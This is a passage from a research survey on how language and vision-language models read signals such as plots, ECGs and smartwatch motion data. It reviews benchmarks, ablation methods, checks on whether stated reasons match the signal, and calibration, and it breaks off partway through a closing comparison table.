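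### Words against pictures

Studies of ordinary images have separated the effect of the words from the effect of the image more cleanly. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had six open models locate a marker on a ruled line, which is similar to reading a value off a plot's axis. The prompt also included a sentence that gave the marker's position as a range. The picture and the sentence disagreed slightly, and they varied how precise each one was.

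An ideal reader would trust the more precise source more. If σₚ is the typical error from the picture alone and σₜ the typical error from the text alone, the picture should get a weight of

w = (1/σₚ²) / (1/σₚ² + 1/σₜ²)

If the text indicates 0.40, the picture shows 0.50 and the model answers 0.43, the picture had a weight of 0.3. All six models gave the picture more weight as it became more precise relative to the text, but their adjustments were only 11 to 82 percent as large as the ideal reader's. Between 39 and 78 percent of answers copied the exact midpoint of the stated range. A weight of 0.3 therefore often meant that the model copied the text most of the time and read the picture otherwise.

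General knowledge influenced the answers less. The same study recoloured objects in photographs, such as making a banana purple, and asked for the colour. Models named the colour in the picture for 64 to 79 percent of the clear images. Calling the object a banana rather than "the object" lowered the probability of that answer by 4 to 9 percentage points. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that a user's remark or a stated value in the prompt misleads models more than the names of the classes do.

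Labelled examples can weaken a model's prior. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models about edited pictures, such as a peacock with three legs, for which a model often answers "two". They also used pictures that looked unedited, where the usual answer was right. Each prompt could include up to 32 solved examples from other pictures, with the answer options balanced as evenly as possible.

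With 16 examples, the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, improved by 27.2 points on the pictures that contradicted expectations and by 2.9 points on the ordinary ones. The 32B version gained 15.1 points on the contradictory pictures and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the answer format, scores on both kinds should have improved about equally. The models could evidently detect the unusual features but defaulted to the expected answer without the examples.

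Examples helped small models much less, and made the 8B model worse at judging which way unusually posed objects faced. They also lowered the 32B model's accuracy at counting legs on ordinary animals by 7 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to weak counting ability. Since the examples included edited animals, they may also have taught the model to expect unusual numbers of legs.

The same method could help with signals. If labelled windows from other people raise a model's accuracy mainly where the words mislead, the model could probably already read the signal without them. If they don't help, the model may be unable to read it. The researchers' version of neutral codes replaced object names with phrases like "target object" and has the limitation described above. They interpret gains in that condition as the model learning the task from examples, not as a measure of what it can detect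 without them.

Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* that models rely heavily on wording, but their test without the images indicates that the words alone explain few of the correct answers. They wrote new questions about 540 images from older benchmarks, and six open models got only 1–9 percent of these right without the images. Even on the original questions, removing the images cut accuracy from 40–69 percent to 5–9 percent.

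Scores fell sharply on questions written from the image alone, from 49.8 to 10.0 percent for the model Phi-4 Multimodal. The new questions were also harder, and human reviewers corrected 43 percent of the reference answers. In other versions of the test, adding solved examples about the same image raised accuracy by 8.0 to 18.5 points on average, but the examples may have supplied facts that the model had missed. In a test with signals, taking the examples from other recordings would avoid this problem.

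### The same tests on plots

*CaTS-Bench* removed the plot from prompts that also contained the numbers and a description of the data. The captions that models wrote hardly changed, and some became more accurate. The paper concludes that models rely mainly on textual priors, but this test doesn't show that, because the remaining text still contained the signal as numbers. A model that read every digit correctly could write an accurate caption without the plot. Testing for a text prior would require removing the numbers too, leaving only the description.

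A matching task in the same benchmark is better evidence that models have trouble with plots. Each model received a caption and a series and had to pick the matching plot. All the models scored close to chance, while people were nearly perfect.

Yet models do extract some information from plots. Another task gave eight models a series of six values and asked for the value at a certain time. Seven models scored higher with only a plot than with only the numbers, and one scored the same, even though the plot labeled only the starting time. GPT-5.1 got 58.7 percent from the plot and 46.7 percent from the numbers. The paper describes scores of 20 to 35 percent on this kind of question as near chance. Each score comes from 75 questions, so a gap of this size for a single model is uncertain, but the direction is consistent across models. General knowledge of the subject couldn't supply a particular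 value, so the models probably read these answers from the plotted line.

### When the model ignores the text

The opposite error is to credit a model with using text that makes no difference to it. Several forecasting systems take news or reports alongside a series, and their developers report lower errors than with the series alone. Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics or Structure?*, audited three of them. They replaced the text in five ways, left the numbers alone and measured the change in average squared error. The last row shows the usual comparison, in which the developers switch off the text branch. All figures are percentages, and a plus sign means a larger error:

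| Text supplied | AURORA | MM-TSFlib | TaTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.02 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| One fixed sentence | +0.03 | +0.16 | 0.00 |
| Real text from another date | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Real text on another subject | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| The future values themselves | +0.02 | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Text branch off | 0.00 | +1.87 | +7.54 |

Switching off the text branch made two of the systems worse, yet replacing the text had almost no effect. The explanation was a column of numbers that came with the dataset, a forecast that a language model had made from each series' own past. Both systems mix it into their output. In TaTS the calculation is

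forecast = 0.5 × (network's output) + 0.5 × (column)

Turning off the text branch also turned off this column, so the usual comparison included the column's effect in the apparent benefit of the text. When Sridhar and colleagues kept the text and set the column to zero, MM-TSFlib's error rose by 1.5 percent, which accounts for most of the 1.9 percent difference in the usual comparison. TaTS's error rose by 20 percent, but that figure is inflated because zeroing half of a forecast also shrinks the forecast. AURORA doesn't use the column, and it gained nothing from text in this audit.

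The finding comes from one dataset, in which the systems' text encoders produce almost identical representations for consecutive texts. The encoders are also old and were not updated during training, and they may not have been able to process the future values as quantities. A current language model that reads the text directly could well behave differently. The same kinds of replacement text would be a good way to test such a model, with fixed text to check whether content matters at all, text from another date to check whether timing matters, and text on another subject to check whether relevance matters.

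### Removing an input or retraining without it

In their audit, Sridhar and colleagues retrained MM-TSFlib and TaTS on each altered version of the text, but ran AURORA on the altered text without retraining it. Removing an input at test time shows how much a trained model relies on it. Retraining without the input lets the model learn to use whatever remains, so it shows whether the task requires that input.

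Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMTA*, did both with TimeOmni-v, a model with separate encoders for video or images, text and signals. Their benchmark covers nine fields, including robotics, driving and hospital care. The classification scores are macro F1, reduced when a model gives unusable answers. Removing the video or images at test time lowered TimeOmni-v's average from 0.601 to 0.349, and removing the signals lowered it to 0.406.

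The two tests agreed on the hospital task, which was to predict deaths and discharges from chest X-rays, written reports and vital signs such as heart rate. Removing the vital signs at test time raised the score from 0.602 to 0.615, a difference well within chance for 150 cases. Retraining without them didn't hurt performance either, so the trained model hardly used the vital signs and the task as set didn't require them.

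Removing an input at test time can mislead if no model is also retrained without that input. In one task, TimeOmni-v had to recognise 40 actions from video of a moving skeleton and from five motion sensors on the body. Removing the video cut its score from 0.343 to 0.006, which shows how heavily it relied on the video. The sensors may still contain enough information to recognise many of the actions, but finding out would require training a model on the sensors alone, and the retraining experiments did not include this task.

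Removing an input can also raise a model's score. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a general model not trained for these tasks, had to judge whether people wearing a headset carried out a procedure correctly. Its score rose from 0.257 to 0.481 when the researchers removed the signals, which it received as long strings of digits. There were two possible answers, so 0.481 is about the score expected from guessing. The digits had apparently disrupted its answers, a quarter of which were unusable with the full input.

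Retraining TimeOmni-v without text, images or both raised its error on the three forecasting tasks by 20 to 81 percent. These inputs appear to help, unlike the text in the audit. But removing inputs only tests whether the model does better with them than without them. Training it on text from other dates would show whether the text's content made the difference.

Someone who only prompts a commercial model usually can't retrain it, but they can train a small classifier on the metadata alone. In the invented example, the classifier would predict the activity from the time of day and be tested on new windows. If it got 60 percent right, the language model's 62 percent would be weak evidence that the model had used the signal, even though the model's score fell to 48 percent when the signal was removed.

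## Checking the reasons and the confidence a model gives

A model that answers a question about a signal usually gives reasons too, and plausible reasons make the answer easier to trust. But a model can choose a label first and then list features that normally go with it. For example, it may support the answer "walking" with "a steady rhythm of two swings a second" because walking usually has one, whether or not this recording does.

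A model can use the signal to reach its answer and still give reasons that barely depend on it. Oh and colleagues asked ECG-R1, a model trained on heart recordings, yes-or-no questions about diagnoses. On one dataset, it got 86 percent right with the ECG and 50 percent, the same as guessing, without it. They also had it justify each diagnosis in four steps: choose a criterion, decide whether the recording meets it, locate and measure the feature, and draw the conclusion. ECG-R1 completed an average of 1.79 steps per finding with the ECG and 1.51 without it.

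Claude Opus 4.5 cited Q waves that were not in the recording. Xu and colleagues suspect that it worked backwards from its diagnosis, partly because it wrote the diagnosis before the reasons. This order is weak evidence, since a model may put its conclusion first as a matter of style.

Deleting the cited evidence is a better test. *TRIAGE* (2026) presents a system that predicts patients' risk from irregularly timed medical measurements and writes out its reasons. For 1,000 patients, the researchers deleted measurements that the reasons cited and ran the system again, then compared this with deleting the same number at random. Random deletions hardly changed the predictions, but the predictions changed more and more as the researchers deleted more of the cited measurements. When they deleted all of them, agreement with the original predictions fell below chance. The predictions therefore depended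 on the cited evidence, though perhaps not in the way the reasons described. For a window of watch data, the equivalent test would be to flatten the stretch that the model cites in one copy and an equally long stretch elsewhere in another.

### Checking claimed features with code

Xu and colleagues built ECG_ReasonEval to score perception and deduction separately. To score perception, an agent (here, a language model that writes and runs programs) splits an explanation into findings, such as "irregular intervals between beats", and writes code to test each one against the recording. A trained network helps by marking where each wave begins and ends.

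They tested this checker on a random sample of 1,000 recordings with cardiologists' notes, using a tenth for tuning. On the rest, it confirmed 83.0 percent of the cardiologists' findings, and every finding in 66.9 percent of the notes. They then reversed the descriptions, for example by changing "wide" to "narrow" and "elevation" to "depression". The checker still fully accepted 12.4 percent of the reversed notes.

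To score deduction, the system removes the diagnosis name from the explanation and searches a database of diagnostic criteria for similar entries. The score used here is the share of the five most similar entries that belong to the correct diagnosis. Criteria written by three physicians scored 75 to 78 percent.

The table gives each model's average over four tasks, in percent. The tasks had between 8 and about 35 possible answers, so random guessing would be right about 8 percent of the time. The comparison included no classifier trained for these tasks.

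| Model | Findings confirmed | Explanations fully confirmed | Deduction | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTSLM | 58 | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| QoQ-Med | 55 | 8 | 14 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, digits | 59 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, plot | 56 | 5 | 22 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, plot | 65 | 16 | 35 | 35 |

QoQ-Med, like OpenTSLM, has a trained signal encoder. Xu and colleagues conclude that such models perceive signals well but lack medical knowledge, while Claude deduces well but reports features that aren't in the signal. The averages only weakly support the claim that the encoder models perceive better, because the checker confirmed about the same share of Claude's findings as of the encoder models' findings. A larger share of the encoder models' explanations had every finding confirmed, mainly because each model did well on one task. Explanations with more findings are also less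 likely to pass that test. If each finding has an independent 56 percent chance of being confirmed, about 31 percent of explanations with two findings will pass, but only 6 percent of those with five.

The models' explanations also passed completely about as often as the reversed notes did, so some of the explanations that passed were probably wrong. The comparison is rough because the two sets of texts differ.

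Deduction scores almost match the share of correct answers, partly because the score counts only criteria for the true diagnosis. A model that misreads the recording and then reasons perfectly from its mistake therefore scores low. Xu and colleagues report a correlation with accuracy of 0.70 for deduction and 0.18 for perception, and the scoring rule probably explains much of the 0.70. The physicians' deduction scores are not a fair target either, since the physicians wrote criteria for a named diagnosis without having to read a recording.

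The checker runs on Claude Opus 4.5, which is also one of the tested models, so it might interpret its own vague phrases generously. The scores show no obvious favouritism, though, and anyone can inspect the code the checker writes. The results depend heavily on which model does the checking. The older Claude 3 Haiku confirmed only 51 percent of cardiologists' findings, compared with 83 percent for Opus 4.5.

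Physicians reviewed the failures in the tuning sample and attributed 63 percent to the network that marks the waves. In another 17 percent, they agreed with the checker's result rather than the cardiologist's note. Their review did not cover false claims that the checker accepted, which matter more to someone deciding whether to trust an explanation.

### Causes that the recording does not show

An explanation can describe every feature correctly and still give a cause that no evidence supports. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,922 explanations of unusual days in college students' records of activity, sleep and mood. Three small models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-5 nano, wrote the explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each one for 16 kinds of overreach, such as naming an unsupported cause or sounding too certain.

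The average explanation showed just over two of the 16. The models often described the day correctly and then attributed it to stress, fatigue or social withdrawal. The prompt invited some of this speculation by asking what might have caused the unusual day.

Overreach fell by about 40 percent when the models were told to stay within the evidence, mention missing data and separate observation from inference. It fell by about 60 percent for GPT-5 nano but only 6 to 18 percent for Qwen, depending on the dataset. Supplying more data did not reliably help. In one dataset, adding the student's classes and deadlines did not change the overreach score, perhaps because it gave the models more material for unsupported explanations.

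More cautious wording doesn't solve the problem. "This may reflect stress" is still unsupported if nothing in the data bears on stress. The size of the effect is uncertain because the human check was limited. Two of the researchers marked 100 explanations and agreed 75 percent of the time on whether an explanation contained any overreach, but their marks were compared only with each other's, not with Claude's.

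### What a written description fixes

To test whether perception was the only obstacle, *Towards Time Series Reasoning with LLMs* used GPT-4o's captions in place of the series in Merrill and colleagues' questions about where a series came from. These are the models' scores in percent, compared with 25 for guessing and 66 for people:

| Input | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
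| Digits separated by commas | 44 | 39 | 25 | 24 |
| Largest plot | 61 | 42 | – | – |
| Written description | 46 | 46 | 26 | 24 |

GPT-4 got 46 percent right from the descriptions, but GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B did no better than guessing with the same text. These two models couldn't use the information even when it was in words, so perception can't have been their only problem. GPT-4o's result is harder to interpret because its own descriptions must have left out useful details. It scored 15 points lower with them than with the largest plot.

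Newer models do much better when the description is accurate and complete. When Oh and colleagues supplied all the correct findings for each diagnosis in one dataset, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 64 to 92 percent. Although such a list gives away much of the answer, the result suggests that reading the signal was the larger obstacle for that model.

### Longer reasoning

Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Events from Time Series using Language Models*, gave models a team's chance of winning over the course of a game and asked which of four lists of events matched it. The games took place after the models' training data ended, and the lists did not name teams or players. On basketball, GPT-4o scored 41 percent and the reasoning model o1 scored 83 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Prompting models to work step by step, with a worked example, improved results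 by an average of 4.5 percent on basketball and 9.6 percent on American football.

The researchers also examined about 5,000 answers from a smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Its accuracy peaked when the reasoning was about 1,400 tokens long. In short answers, it often reached a conclusion without checking each event. In answers of more than 3,000 tokens, it corrected itself an average of 14.1 times, compared with 7.4 times in the length range where it was most accurate.

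Stopping the model at 1,400 tokens might not help, because hard questions probably lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. Testing this would require running the same questions with different limits. TSRBench came closer to such a test and found that more reasoning effort raised overall scores.

Other studies found no benefit from step-by-step prompts. Zhou and Yu saw none in anomaly detection, and *Towards Time Series Reasoning with LLMs* found no significant difference for GPT-4o on 11 two-class tasks. In the study by Yoon and colleagues, step-by-step prompts lowered GPT-4o's accuracy with numbers. These studies tested 2024 models that were not trained to reason at length, mostly on tasks that depend on recognising a pattern. The gains appeared with reasoning models or on questions with several steps, such as matching ten events to ten changes in a series. This fits the split between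 perception and deduction, since further reasoning can't recover a feature that the model misread.

### Stated confidence

Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that 80 percent of the answers given with 80 percent confidence are right. Suppose a model labels 100 windows. It gives 90 percent confidence for 60 of them but gets only 42 right, or 70 percent, so it is overconfident by 20 points. It gives 60 percent confidence for the other 40 and gets 24 right, or 60 percent, so its confidence on those is calibrated.

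The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here it is

(42 × 0.1² + 18 × 0.9² + 24 × 0.4² + 16 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.246

A lower Brier score is better, and stating 50 percent confidence every time would score 0.25. This model is right 66 percent of the time, yet its stated confidence is hardly more informative than a constant 50 percent. Stating 66 percent for every window would score 0.224 and be calibrated overall, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check, because that requires confidence to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

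Two models were barely more confident when they were right than when they were wrong in *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Akar, Kokulu and Sert, 2026). Each model read 36 ECG images five times and judged whether a heart artery was blocked. ChatGPT 5.2's confidence averaged 75.1 percent when it was right and 72.7 percent when it was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro's averaged 93.9 and 92.7 percent, although its majority answers were right for only 56 percent of the images. Gemini's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50 percent every time.

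That is a small test of one diagnosis, and there is little evidence about confidence on other signals. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in tests that did not involve signals. Models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Since signal tasks are often hard for models, it is safer to assume overconfidence.

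### Repeated runs and declining to answer

Asking a model the same question several times in separate chats is another way to measure its reliability. Akar and colleagues measured agreement between the five runs with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of answers. It was 0.24 for one model and 0.49 for the other. If each model answered yes and no equally often, two runs would agree on about 62 percent of recordings for the first model and 75 percent for the second, compared with 50 percent for random answers.

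A model can give consistent answers across repeated runs and still be wrong. Stelling, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, gave five models 13 ECGs, five times each, with six classification tasks per recording. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, with an average kappa of 0.73, but the least accurate, at 52.3 percent. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 was the most accurate, at 64.9 percent, but had a kappa of only 0.03. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 75.6 percent, more than any of the models.

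ERNIE's kappa may understate its consistency. If a model answers "normal" almost every time, its runs agree often, but kappa counts most of that agreement as chance. With only 13 recordings, the ranking of the models is also uncertain. Disagreement between runs is still a useful warning when a question has one correct answer, because at least one of the runs must be wrong.

There is even less evidence on whether models decline to answer when a signal can't support an answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models do badly on unanswerable questions, but it did not test signals, and no comparable test seems to do so. A user can build a small test by mixing ordinary windows with recordings from a disconnected sensor or windows too short to show the behaviour in question. The ordinary windows are needed because a model that always declined would otherwise get a perfect score.

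### Ask for the feature, its time and its size

The most direct check is to ask the model for the time, channel and size of each feature it relied on, and then measure those features in the signal. Asking for the features before revealing the possible labels makes it harder for the model to fit them to an answer.

A model can get a general description right from knowledge alone, so it is worth also asking for the time and size of what it describes. Oh and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on 73 recordings. It chose the right diagnostic criterion 96 percent of the time and judged correctly whether the recording met that criterion 61 percent of the time. It picked the right stretch of the recording in 53 percent of cases and the right range for the measurement in 36 percent. Two physicians scored at least 95 percent on each of the last two tasks.

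Suppose a model labels a window of smartwatch accelerometer data "walking" and cites 1.9 swings a second on the x axis from 0 to 7 seconds, with peaks about 0.3 g above the average. A short program finds 13 peaks between 0.5 and 6.9 seconds. That is 12 intervals in 6.4 seconds, or about 1.9 a second, and the peaks are on average 0.28 g above the signal's mean.

The tolerances should be set before measuring. Oh and colleagues accepted a time interval that a model gave in its own words if its overlap with the true interval was at least half of the total time the two covered. Here the overlap is 6.4 of 7 seconds, or 91 percent. The claimed height is within 10 percent of the measured one, so all three claims pass.

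If the program had found no regular peaks, the label might still be right, but the stated reason would not support it. Finding the peaks may not be enough to identify walking either, because scrubbing a pan could produce the same rhythm. The model should therefore also name a feature that would distinguish walking from the most likely alternative, and say when it occurs and how large it is so that the user can measure it.

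## Recognising activities from motion sensors

In activity recognition, a model receives a few seconds of motion data and picks the person's activity from a list. The data usually come from an accelerometer and a gyroscope with three axes each, so a phone or watch typically supplies six channels.

The same activity can look very different from one recording to the next. Body, hardware and device position all affect the signal, as Cai and colleagues described. So do the direction the device faces and the wearer's clothing, according to *Foundation Models Defining A New Era In Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (Bian, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 132 papers. Even one person's signal changes as they tire or the device slips. Someone pushing a pram hardly moves their wrists, so a watch may record little while a phone in their pocket registers every step. Labels vary too, because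 activities overlap (cooking involves standing and walking) and each dataset has its own list of activities.

### Early claims

*Penetrative AI* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration, using 165 recordings from one model of phone. The phone's own step counter reduced ten seconds of acceleration, or 6,000 numbers, to a line such as "step count: 5/min". The prompt also gave the number of satellites in view and the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 correctly judged whether the user was moving or stationary every time, and GPT-3.5 did so 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But a simple threshold on the step count would probably have done as well. GPT-4 was also better than guessing at the harder question of whether the user was indoors or outdoors, getting 88 percent right, and 94 percent once the prompt explained the readings and included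 a worked example.

The models' knowledge was most useful for the Wi-Fi names. For example, GPT-4 inferred from them that a user was probably in a Hong Kong shopping mall. Ordinary software had already interpreted the motion signal.

Ji, Zheng and Wu (2024), in *HARGPT*, gave GPT-4 the motion data as digits. One task used wrist acceleration from CAPTURE-24 and four classes: sleeping, walking, cycling and "sit-stand". The other used the HHAR dataset, in which nine people carried phones at the waist, and asked whether the person was going up or down stairs. They reduced both signals to 10 samples a second. The prompt named the device, its position and the sampling rate, and ended by asking either for a step-by-step analysis or for a direct answer. These are the macro F1 scores:

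| Method | Four wrist activities | Up or down stairs |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | about 0.25 | about 0.50 |
| GPT-4, direct answer | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Best trained model, new people | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Same trained model, familiar people | 0.62 | 0.98 |

Ji and colleagues concluded that language models can recognise activities zero-shot and outperform trained models on people not seen in training. The scores are striking for 2024, but the trained models were weak. The best one on the wrist data had an F1 of only 0.28 for walking, which has one of the clearest rhythms of any activity. It did hardly better on people it had trained on, so new people weren't the main problem. On the stairs task, another trained model fell from 0.94 on familiar people to 0.33 on new ones, about the same as always answering "upstairs". The dataset had nine people, probably only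 two of them in the new group, so one unusual phone position could have caused much of that drop.

The paper also doesn't report how many windows GPT-4 classified, so the margins of error are unknown. GPT-4 sometimes described how to tell the activities apart without choosing one, and the paper doesn't explain how those replies were scored.

### Twenty activities from a day of watch data

A year later, Zhang and colleagues found almost no ability of this kind when they compared two general models with SensorLM, their model trained on smartwatch data. Each test case was one day of data from a Fitbit or Pixel Watch, and the model had to choose which of 20 activities the wearer had done. The options included running, swimming, golf and indoor climbing. The table includes AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen other case:

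| Model | AUROC | Macro F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | about 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| SensorLM | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

The general models had F1 scores below 0.05, which suggests that they kept giving the same few answers. A simple classifier built on SensorLM's encoder and trained on labelled examples reached an F1 of 0.57 on a less balanced test set.

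This test was very different from HARGPT's. The general models received no motion signal, only a table of heart rate, step counts, skin temperature and other features, averaged over ten-minute periods. A twelve-minute bike ride would fall across two or three of the 144 rows, and the prompt didn't specify when the activity took place. SensorLM's input also left out the time of the activity, but it included a value for every minute.

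SensorLM had also learned from captions that named activities. Its zero-shot AUROC was 0.84 when the training captions described both trends in the data and the activities people had logged. When the captions contained only trends or statistics, the AUROC was 0.50 or 0.51, no better than the general models. "Zero-shot" here means that SensorLM had no extra training for the test, although it had already seen many recordings paired with activity names.

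The number of options doesn't explain the general models' failure, because Gemini also did poorly with only two. Its balanced accuracy in telling cardio from strength training was 0.50, the same as guessing, while SensorLM's was 0.66. In telling locomotion from stationary exercise, Gemini scored 0.55 and SensorLM 0.58. SensorLM's modest lead there suggests that a day of summaries is a poor basis for some of these distinctions.

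### One model call for each sensor position

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SensingAgents*, used short windows and several sensors at once. In the Shoaib dataset, ten people walked, jogged, sat, stood, cycled and went up and down stairs with phones on the wrist, upper arm and belt and in their pockets. Each window lasted two seconds, with 50 samples a second. Six channels from four positions come to 2,400 numbers per window. None of these methods had labelled examples:

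| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 14 |
| One model, original readings | 30.2 |
| One model, downsampled readings and statistics | 50.5 |
| Several models that write their own analysis code | 61.3 |
| SensingAgents | 79.5 |

SensingAgents first calls Claude Sonnet 4.6 separately for each sensor position. In each call, the model can run ready-made programs that measure the strength of the movement, its main frequencies, the regularity of the steps and the asymmetry of the up-and-down motion. It then writes a short report proposing an activity. If the reports conflict, SensingAgents uses one call to make the case for a more active explanation, another to make the case for a less active one, and a final call to decide.

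Accuracy fell by 23 points when one model received all positions together, by 19 when the measuring programs were unavailable, and by 11 when a majority vote replaced the debate. Cheaper models still scored between 73 and 79 percent in the full system, which suggests that much of the performance comes from dividing the work and from the programs.

The remaining mistakes show that accuracy depends heavily on which activities are on the list. SensingAgents recognised walking 95 percent of the time, but it confused sitting with standing in roughly a quarter of the windows for those two activities. When the phone is still, its angle is almost the only difference between them. SensingAgents also labelled about a fifth of the stair windows as walking. A two-second window covers around four steps, which Zheng and colleagues found too short to measure the asymmetry that separates climbing from descending.

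The paper also compares SensingAgents with two trained models. IMU-BERT, a network designed for motion data, fell from 98.4 percent on familiar people to 70.1 on new ones, and a simpler classifier fell from 85.2 to 71.3. Both were trained on a single person and tested on nine others. The drops show how badly a model can fail when it has learned one person's way of moving, but they are little evidence about models trained on many people.

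SensingAgents also depends on human preparation. Its designers knew the seven activities, wrote a program aimed at stairs, and chose another program partly because it separated still from moving activities in the observed data. The paper also overstates the system's lead over a single model, giving it as about 40 points in one place and more than 50 in another. Based on the scores, the lead is 29 points over the better single model and 49 over the one given the original readings.

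The system is far too slow and expensive for continuous use. One window takes about 62,000 tokens and 55 seconds with Claude Sonnet 4.6. An hour of non-overlapping two-second windows would need 112 million tokens.

### When extra features didn't help

In September 2026, *More Features Are Not More Evidence* (Konak, 2026) tested whether adding more measured features improves recognition further, using two general models. Claude Sonnet 5 is an ordinary language model, while Jev, from TypeSafe AI, takes a description and a list of options and returns a choice with probabilities. Neither received any labelled examples.

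The test used 1,800 five-second windows of acceleration from three public datasets, with 50 windows per activity. The first version of the prompt had 20 features: the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and average square of each axis and of the overall acceleration. The second added 12 more, including the main frequencies and the correlations between axes. The third kept all 32 numbers and added an English description that called many of them low, moderate or high. For comparison, a random forest (a standard classifier built from many decision trees) learned from the same 32 features, always training on everyone except the person being tested. These are the accuracies in percent:

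| | WISDM (watch) | UCI341 (phone) | PAMAP2 (hand or wrist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of activities | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Guessing | 5.6 | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| Jev, 20 features | 7.3 | 17.7 | 15.7 |
| Jev, 32 features | 5.6 | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| Jev, 32 features and description | 11.2 | 23.7 | 16.2 |
| Claude, 20 features | 12.8 | 33.0 | 18.0 |
| Claude, 32 features | 14.2 | 29.3 | 23.7 |
| Claude, 32 features and description | 14.7 | 32.7 | 24.3 |
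| Random forest, 32 features | 70.6 | 89.0 | 80.3 |

With the extra numbers, Jev labelled all but six of the 1,800 windows "walking". Claude did somewhat better with them than without them on two datasets and slightly worse on the third. The random forest's scores show that the 32 features contain enough information to recognise most of the activities, so the general models failed to use that information.

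Adding the description helped Jev somewhat, but it also made the prompt longer and repeated every measurement. Konak cautions that the experiment can't show which of these changes helped. Jev's probabilities did not reflect its accuracy. On the phone data with the description, its top choice had an average probability of 58 percent but was right 24 percent of the time.

Having to return a label from the list probably limited Claude's performance. It typically answered in about 1.5 seconds, so it can hardly have reasoned at length. Some labels were also cryptic, such as "soup" and "catch" on WISDM.

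### Smart homes, where the events have names

Language models do far better when the sensors report events that people already have words for. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Recognizers for Activities of Daily Living* (Civitarese, Fiori and colleagues, 2024) introduced ADL-LLM, which uses sensors fixed around a home. A magnetic sensor detects when someone has opened the fridge, a pressure mat when they are on the couch, and a smart plug when the television is on. Simple rules turn 16 or 60 seconds of events into a few sentences, starting with the time of day, and GPT-3.5 then chooses an activity based on that description.

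The table gives weighted and unweighted F1 scores. The weighted score counts common activities more, and the unweighted score is the average of the published scores for each activity. The trained network, DeepConvLSTM, learned from 30 percent of the data, including data from the people it was tested on.

| | UCI ADL, home A | UCI ADL, home B | MARBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of activities | 8 | 9 | 11 |
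| Guessing (unweighted) | about 0.13 | about 0.11 | about 0.09 |
| GPT-3.5, weighted | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Trained network, weighted | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5, unweighted | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Trained network, unweighted | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

A model older than any that failed on motion data therefore matched a trained network. It was especially useful for rare activities. On MARBLE, it scored 0.71 for leaving home, while the network scored zero because it had too few examples to learn from.

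This is partly because some events almost identify the activity. Switching on the television, for example, points to "watching TV". The time of day also helps to separate breakfast from lunch. Without such clues, GPT-3.5 struggled, scoring 0.13 for setting the table and 0.25 for clearing it, since both involve the same cupboards and drawers. In home B, it often guessed that the resident was relaxing on the couch, probably because that person liked to eat in the living room. The trained network could learn this habit, which GPT-3.5 couldn't infer from general knowledge.

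The wording of the events mattered greatly, and an earlier, plainer style of description lowered the weighted scores to between 0.35 and 0.55. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference, perhaps because there is little left to work out once the events have names.

Civitarese and colleagues also chose data that suited the method. They avoided the widely used CASAS datasets, which consist mainly of room motion detectors, because early trials on such data gave unreliable results. They left out MARBLE's smartwatch acceleration data because they couldn't turn it directly into sentences, and dropped the dishwashing activity because it depended on that data. Zhang, Qin and Chen found the same contrast when they tested how models respond to users who contradict their sensors. The models followed home event logs more often than acceleration features.

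### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement disappears once the scores are on one scale. The next table uses balanced accuracy, which equals plain accuracy when all activities are equally common, an assumption made here for SensingAgents. The last column corrects for guessing, as Cohen's kappa does. It gives (score − guessing) / (100 − guessing) as a percentage, so 0 means no better than guessing and 100 means no mistakes.

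| Test | Activities | Score (%) | Above guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Gemini, daily summaries | 20 | 7 | 2 |
| Konak, Claude, best input, WISDM | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Konak, Claude, best input, PAMAP2 | 12 | 24 | 17 |
| Konak, Claude, best input, UCI341 | 6 | 33 | 20 |
| Zheng and colleagues, original readings | 7 | 30 | 19 |
| Zheng and colleagues, readings and statistics | 7 | 51 | 42 |
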